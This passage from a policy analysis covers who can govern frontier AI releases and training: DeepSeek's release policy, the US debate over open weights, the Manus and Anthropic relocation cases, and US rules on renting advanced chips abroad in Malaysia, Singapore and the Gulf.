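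Judging each area separately is sensible, because a model that is mediocre overall can still be the best open model for hacking. Comparing a model with other open models also makes some sense, since publishing a weaker model adds little danger when attackers can already download a stronger one. But this comparison lets the least careful publisher raise the limit for everyone else. If another company published a model that was excellent at hacking, DeepSeek could put a slightly weaker one in L1 and skip the critical-risk analysis. The most permissive developer anywhere would then set the limit for DeepSeek's standard procedure, much as the more permissive state sets the world's open level.

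DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Its own committee must approve L2 and L3 releases. The policy requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, but a company that wants to publish would still make the final decision. In future model cards (the documents that accompany a release), DeepSeek will at least explain which risks it evaluated and why it published the model. The Chinese government could turn much of this policy into law fairly easily if it wanted to.

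### Washington's reluctance to restrict

The United States has no law that requires permission to publish a model's weights, and most of its industry opposes one. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed. Axios reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined.

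Amodei replied that the company had never called for a ban on open models, and described less capable ones as "a public good". He thought banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals. He wanted tighter control of the ingredients and behaviours that could make powerful models dangerous, including the sale of advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

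Both positions suit the companies that hold them. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Google and OpenAI also depend mainly on closed models, so their signatures are a little more surprising. Amodei's point about a ban on use is still right, because a ban would take a cheap tool away from American hospitals that obeyed it without affecting attackers abroad. The same objection applies to a Homeland Security procurement ban in October, which, according to 虎嗅, keeps American software companies from building DeepSeek's models into their products.

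American export law is a poor tool for stopping the publication of weights because it generally does not restrict published technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations that China later proposed. The rule exempted open weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June 2026 order against Anthropic treated remote use through an API as a controlled release. In that respect the order went further than China's draft. Both states have therefore planned or imposed controls on models that a company could later switch off, and have left publication largely unrestricted.

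The US government's last big attempt to stop people sharing software, in the early 1990s, went badly. It treated strong encryption as a munition, but Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then, supporters had printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally. The government later relaxed most of the controls, and strong encryption now protects online banking. The case shows how little a state can do after software is released, and that officials can overestimate the harm and underestimate the benefit.

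### What people gain from open weights

Open models are cheap, and users can adapt them and run them without sending private data to another company. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* ranks openness near the top of the factors developers weigh when choosing a model. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that a halt to Chinese releases would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions more than China's own industry.

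Open weights can also improve safety. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly and test a model without the developer's permission. 玉渊谭天 points out that testing a model costs far less than training one, so governments and laboratories without frontier developers can do it. For them, this partly remedies poor feedback. A defender who is not allowed to send confidential code to a foreign company can run an open model locally to look for flaws in the code.

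Open weights also give countries without a frontier developer some independence. Washington could cut off foreign users' access to Fable in June, but nobody can take back a model that a ministry in Nairobi has already downloaded. The irreversibility that makes release dangerous also protects such users from the host states.

These benefits are large for ordinary models, and restricting all open weights would be a mistake. They are a weaker reason to publish a model as soon as it reaches a dangerous new level of capability. Most users would lose little by waiting six months, and defenders could use that time to prepare. Some defenders would need early access, which a developer can give them without publishing the weights.

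### Able to guard the gate, for their own reasons

Supporters of national control can point to China's measures. Within a few months, Beijing went from private meetings to a list of thresholds and a working register, and a leading developer wrote a release policy that looks stricter than anything the state required. According to The Straits Times, the October proposal makes clear that Beijing can stop the outflow, though it is not doing so. Nearly all the strongest open models come from companies that one of the two governments can order not to release them, so the two states' reach is secure until the weights are published.

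The ministry's criteria look different to other countries. It would restrict models partly because they rank among the world's best, which is a reason to protect a commercial asset. It promises easier exports for cooperation among members of WAICO, the international organisation that China is setting up. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry also wants to stop technologies from spreading improperly or getting out of control. There is no reason to doubt that it means this, but Chinese officials will decide what counts as improper. American controls have a similar bias, since the June order applied only to foreigners.

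Criminals can use a Chinese open model against Chinese hospitals too, so Beijing has its own reasons to stop the most dangerous releases. But even though Beijing fully controls publication, COVERAGE can fail when a release brings China customers and influence but does most of its damage in other countries.

### What an international body could add

An international body could test both countries' models before release, without the developers' safeguards and in the same areas of risk. It could also warn every government about what a new closed model can do, which would give defenders three or four months to prepare before an open model catches up. Neither job requires authority over states. A stronger body could delay publication until outside testers had finished. That power would have to bind both countries, because if only one country's releases were delayed, the other's would still set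 the level of open models worldwide.

The United States and China could agree on such a delay between themselves, and this might work almost as well as an international body while nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. A body with wider membership would become more useful as companies elsewhere, such as Mistral, which also publishes weights, developed dangerous models. It would also let other countries argue for their own balance of risk and benefit, though the resulting rules might not be stricter. Many governments depend on cheap open models and fear losing access to American ones, so a majority could well vote for more openness than either the United States or China wants.

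An international body could do much less once the weights are released. It could combine reports of attacks, track dangerous modified versions and ask hosting sites to remove them. It might also persuade cloud companies to check who rents enough chips to run the largest models. These steps could reduce harm, especially from careless criminals, but an international inspector has no more power than a national one to delete copies on private drives.

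If a Chinese developer wants to publish a model that matches the best closed ones at hacking, Chinese officials will have to choose between the benefits of openness and a danger that falls partly on other countries. A public refusal on safety grounds would be strong evidence for national control, particularly if the model posed little threat to China itself. An automatic licence within a few days would be evidence against it, unless independent tests had found the model safe. Testing institutes could also help by publishing the lag between closed and open models separately for hacking and biology, and investigators could record whether attackers had used a hosted or a downloaded model. If most serious attacks involved hosted models, the case for restricting open weights would be considerably weaker than the fact that their release can't be undone suggests.

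## Whether developers and training runs can move to other countries

A host government can stop a dangerous release only while it has power over the developer. It could lose that power in three ways. A company could move its headquarters, staff and computers to another country, or stay at home but train its models in foreign data centres. Its researchers could also resign and start a new company abroad.

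### Why an American company probably could not leave

A government might keep its rules lax if developers could credibly threaten to move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the American AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that they can't credibly make that threat. A company that opened an office in Toronto but still rented Amazon's data centres in Indiana would remain under American control. To escape that control, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property out of the country.

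The president could block a move abroad without asking Congress. AI chips already fall under export-control law, and a company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them even if it sells nothing. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets a president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Managers who defied these restrictions could go to prison.

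A company could hardly leave in secret either. A frontier developer would have to move millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers often move at a time. If it left its chips behind and started again abroad, Washington could press chipmakers not to supply it, since they depend on American equipment and software. The company would also lose its American investors and every international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. Redwood Research expects Washington to use these powers even against a move to an ally, because the move would reduce American leverage over that ally.

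The argument is stronger for chips and money than for the model itself. Congress exempted "informational materials" from the emergency law, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights would qualify. The Commerce Department also removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials would therefore probably need a special order like the one they sent Anthropic in June. Still, a frontier company gets little from its weights without the chips to serve customers and train a successor.

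Businesses that need few machines have found it easier to move. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance left China within months of its founding in 2017 and for years claimed to have no headquarters. American prosecutors reached it through its American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. That took six years, which would be far too slow for a dangerous AI model. However, an AI developer is much easier to find because it needs data centres.

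### The idea of moving Anthropic to an allied country

In early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would declare the company a supply-chain risk. The designation would bar it from working for the Pentagon and other defence contractors. Some Europeans suggested that Anthropic move to Europe.

Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, replied that they were treating Anthropic as a group of engineers, when it depends above all on computing power. Anthropic expected about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from a single project, plus capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data-centre deal. Europe's public supercomputers had about 57,000 AI chips in total. A planned one-gigawatt supercomputer in France had only reached a memorandum of understanding, and the European Union's "AI gigafactories" would not open before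 2028. These counts mix different kinds of chips, but adjusting for the differences would hardly close a roughly eighteenfold gap.

If Anthropic moved abroad, Washington could also cut it off from its American data centres. The move would disrupt the company's plan to sell shares in New York, ideally before OpenAI did. Leicht thought even a public invitation to move would do harm, because Anthropic would have to reject it loudly to avoid further retaliation.

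He would rather see allied democracies gradually attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing power and business. A group of countries that could switch off 10% of the world's capacity for running models could counter threats to cut off its own access. It could also enforce contracts for frontier models and tax some of the profits. In return, it could offer developers government contracts, pension fund money, fast permits and looser copyright rules for training.

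This would give several more governments influence over frontier companies, which would help with COVERAGE. But they would compete for developers by offering lower taxes and lighter rules, and a government that had just won a large data centre might hesitate to impose strict tests on its owner. Leicht also accepts that the United States should keep the right to set some limits on technology transfer, so the new hosts would have only as much influence as it allowed.

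### Manus and its move to Singapore

Butterfly Effect, a Chinese company founded in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, in March 2025. That summer it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December for around $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

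On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. Chinese authorities reportedly barred Manus executives from leaving the country during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition* (2026). On 27 April China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to undo it, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Zhou thinks this was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under investment rules that took effect in 2021. By August Manus was returning to independent operation, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

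Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese agencies told Moonshot and StepFun not to accept American investors without prior clearance. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders who had hoped a Singapore address would let them raise money abroad.

Beijing cared more about where the technology and its makers came from than about where the company was registered. But it let Manus move to Singapore and stepped in only after Meta had bought it, so the case is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if a developer moved and kept its Chinese owners. Manus also ran on other companies' models and was not a frontier developer. And Beijing had unusual leverage, because the executives were in China and Meta earns billions of dollars from Chinese advertisers. It would have had less leverage over founders who had already left and a buyer with no Chinese business.

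### Renting American chips outside China

A developer that only wants foreign chips does not need to move. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, advised in 2009 and 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An operator in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that Nvidia was not allowed to sell to a Chinese developer, and rent them to that developer.

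Moonshot had a $150 million deal of this kind for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Little public information exists on how much training Chinese developers do in Southeast Asia, so the size of this gap in American controls is uncertain.

Washington moved to close the gap in its controls on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later and adds two main licence requirements. One applies to advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based,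 in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The other applies to advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

| Example | Treatment under the November rule |
|---|---|
| A Chinese developer rents 10,000 H100s in any foreign country | Licence required |
| A Chinese online shop rents the same chips to recommend products | Exempt from the data-centre requirement |
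| A Malaysian company buys H100s to train its own model | Licence required because of the country |
| An American company installs H100s in Malaysia for its own use | Exempt if the supplier reports it |
| A French company rents H100s in Norway | No new licence required |

No licence requirement in the table depends on how dangerous the model is or whether anyone has tested it. The rule extends American control over Chinese developers, but a reckless developer from a third country could still train a model in much of the world without anyone's permission.

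"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The News International puts this at roughly 750 H100s. At the chip speed MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 750 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. They could complete a run the size of DeepSeek's V3 within months. The limit therefore seriously hinders frontier training but not smaller projects.

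Morrison Foerster points out that the bureau has anticipated several evasions. Data centres that pool their resources count as one. The licence requirement also applies if an operator buys chips to serve other customers and later switches to Chinese customers. But a Chinese developer might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. It could not easily combine them for one large training run, but it could use them for experiments or to run finished models.

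### Whether the November rule works

Operators that already served large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so most of the evidence is still to come. Moonshot has cancelled its Indonesian deal. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and The News International reports that the rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. American companies' new defences against distillation had already delayed the model, so the chip rule would not be the only cause.

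The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide licence applications case by case, and a lenient policy could remove much of the rule's effect. American policy on chips for China has been inconsistent. Ten months earlier, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had eased reviews for some exports to China itself.

The legal basis for controlling rented computing power could also be stronger. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an American policy institute, finds that export law does not clearly cover it. The November rule avoids this problem by regulating the supply and use of the chips. The Act itself, which the House passed in January, would settle the question, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry and foreign governments are resisting it.

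China has threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Beijing shows little sign of wanting its developers to stop using foreign data centres. Its draft export list might even give them an automatic licence to install restricted models on their own clouds abroad.

### The consent of Malaysia and Singapore

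The United States can punish a Malaysian data centre by stopping its next delivery of chips, but American officials need Malaysia's permission to enter and see who is using the chips it already has. The bureau is trying to get cooperation partly by threat, saying in the rule that it may impose import restrictions and tougher chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

Malaysia has much to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that there was a limit to what it would accept. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepts American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, but rejects any that would stop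 Chinese or other companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. Anwar was talking about manufacturing rather than rented computing, so his remarks were not a refusal to apply the November rule, but they suggest that Malaysia would resist a general exclusion of Chinese companies.

Singapore has offered to facilitate American checks on how companies use the chips. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, added that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). The same article quotes Jacob Helberg, an American official, who wants Singapore to "shape the standard" for trusted AI data centres. If other countries adopted that standard, it would begin to resemble a common rule, though one that Washington had approved.

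In 1982, without the consent of European governments, President Reagan forbade European subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told companies on their soil to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban about five months later. Malaysia has less influence than Britain and France had and cannot easily replace American chips, so it is more likely to comply with American controls, at least while it depends on those chips.

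### Data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates can build large data centres faster than most countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project there takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. Their estimate excludes delays from the war with Iran, and they think the Emirates could fall from first to sixth among the ten countries they compared if the war dragged on. Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE, OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi, so the host government would have to protect the site as well as regulate it.

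Legal control over Stargate UAE is divided. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Washington can regulate the two American companies wherever they work. It also controls the supply of chips, since the November rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A licence can set conditions on who uses the chips and who may inspect them.

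The Emirati government controls the police, the courts and the power supply. It can admit or refuse American inspectors, and in a serious dispute it could seize the data center. The United States could then refuse to send new chips, but those already delivered might keep working for years. American control is therefore strongest before delivery, which is the time to settle inspection rights.

The arrangement is safest while American companies run the site. If Emirati developers got enough chips of their own to train frontier models, the Emirates would become a third host state. Washington would still have influence over those developers through the supply of new chips, but it could not regulate them as it can American companies.

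### What researchers would need to start again

Researchers who left an American or Chinese developer could raise money and hire colleagues fairly quickly. Mistral released its first model about five months after its founding in 2023, although the model was small. A new developer would take much longer to build its own data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 34 months in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, not counting early planning and land permits.

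It would therefore rent chips at first. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $140 million, which a start-up with famous founders could probably raise. Finding a cloud company with that many chips free would be harder. The largest current runs need far more than 10^26 operations.

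Redwood Research doubts that researchers could remember enough of their old employer's methods to compete with American companies. The doubt may be justified at the frontier, but it is less reassuring about a dangerous capability that is already a year or two old.

Governments have some power over people as well as companies. In October 2022 Washington barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and several companies withdrew American staff within days. Washington could try a similar rule for AI, but many leading researchers are foreign nationals, who could escape it by giving up their American residence. Beijing can stop people from leaving the country, as it reportedly did with the Manus executives, but it cannot do this to people who have already left.

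The supply of chips gives Washington more leverage over a new foreign developer. It could make large deliveries to any country conditional on safety tests for the models trained there. So far it has used its power over chips mainly against China.

### Separate deals or a common rule

Separate agreements with the countries that host the computers look manageable, and they would make an international body unnecessary. Few countries have specialised AI data centres, and nearly all of them want American chips. The United States could offer each of them a reliable supply in return for inspections and a promise to shut down forbidden training runs.

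The United States began this way with nuclear technology. From 1955 it supplied research reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements that gave it the right to inspect them. In 1963 it began handing the inspections over to the IAEA, starting with Japan. Meanwhile, Canada had supplied India with a research reactor on a promise of peaceful use, without inspections, and India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from that reactor. The test taught the main suppliers that one supplier with weak terms could undermine everyone else's, so they agreed on common conditions for exports, without creating an authority above themselves.

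China would be the other supplier of AI chips, but Huawei still makes too few to be a real alternative for a country that rejects American terms. If Huawei could fill big foreign orders, Malaysia or the Emirates could use each supplier's offer to bargain for better terms from the other. Washington and Beijing would then need to set the same conditions, which they could agree on between themselves, much as the nuclear suppliers did.

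Countries that would refuse American or Chinese inspectors might admit inspectors from an international body. With its wider membership, the body might also apply the conditions to dangerous training by anyone, including American companies. Belfield has proposed a version of this in which chip imports would depend on certification. Its main weakness is that Washington would have to share a power it now holds almost alone.

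The months after February 2027 should provide some evidence, including how many licences the bureau grants, whether Malaysia and Singapore let American officials verify who is using the chips, and whether Chinese developers rent in less cooperative countries. A better test would come if a company from neither host state prepared a large training run in a third country and Washington thought the run dangerous. If the United States could stop it by talking to the chip supplier and the local government, separate deals would look sufficient. If the local government refused and the chips were already in place, Washington would have to choose between tolerating the run and using force or sanctions against a country that had never agreed to any limit.
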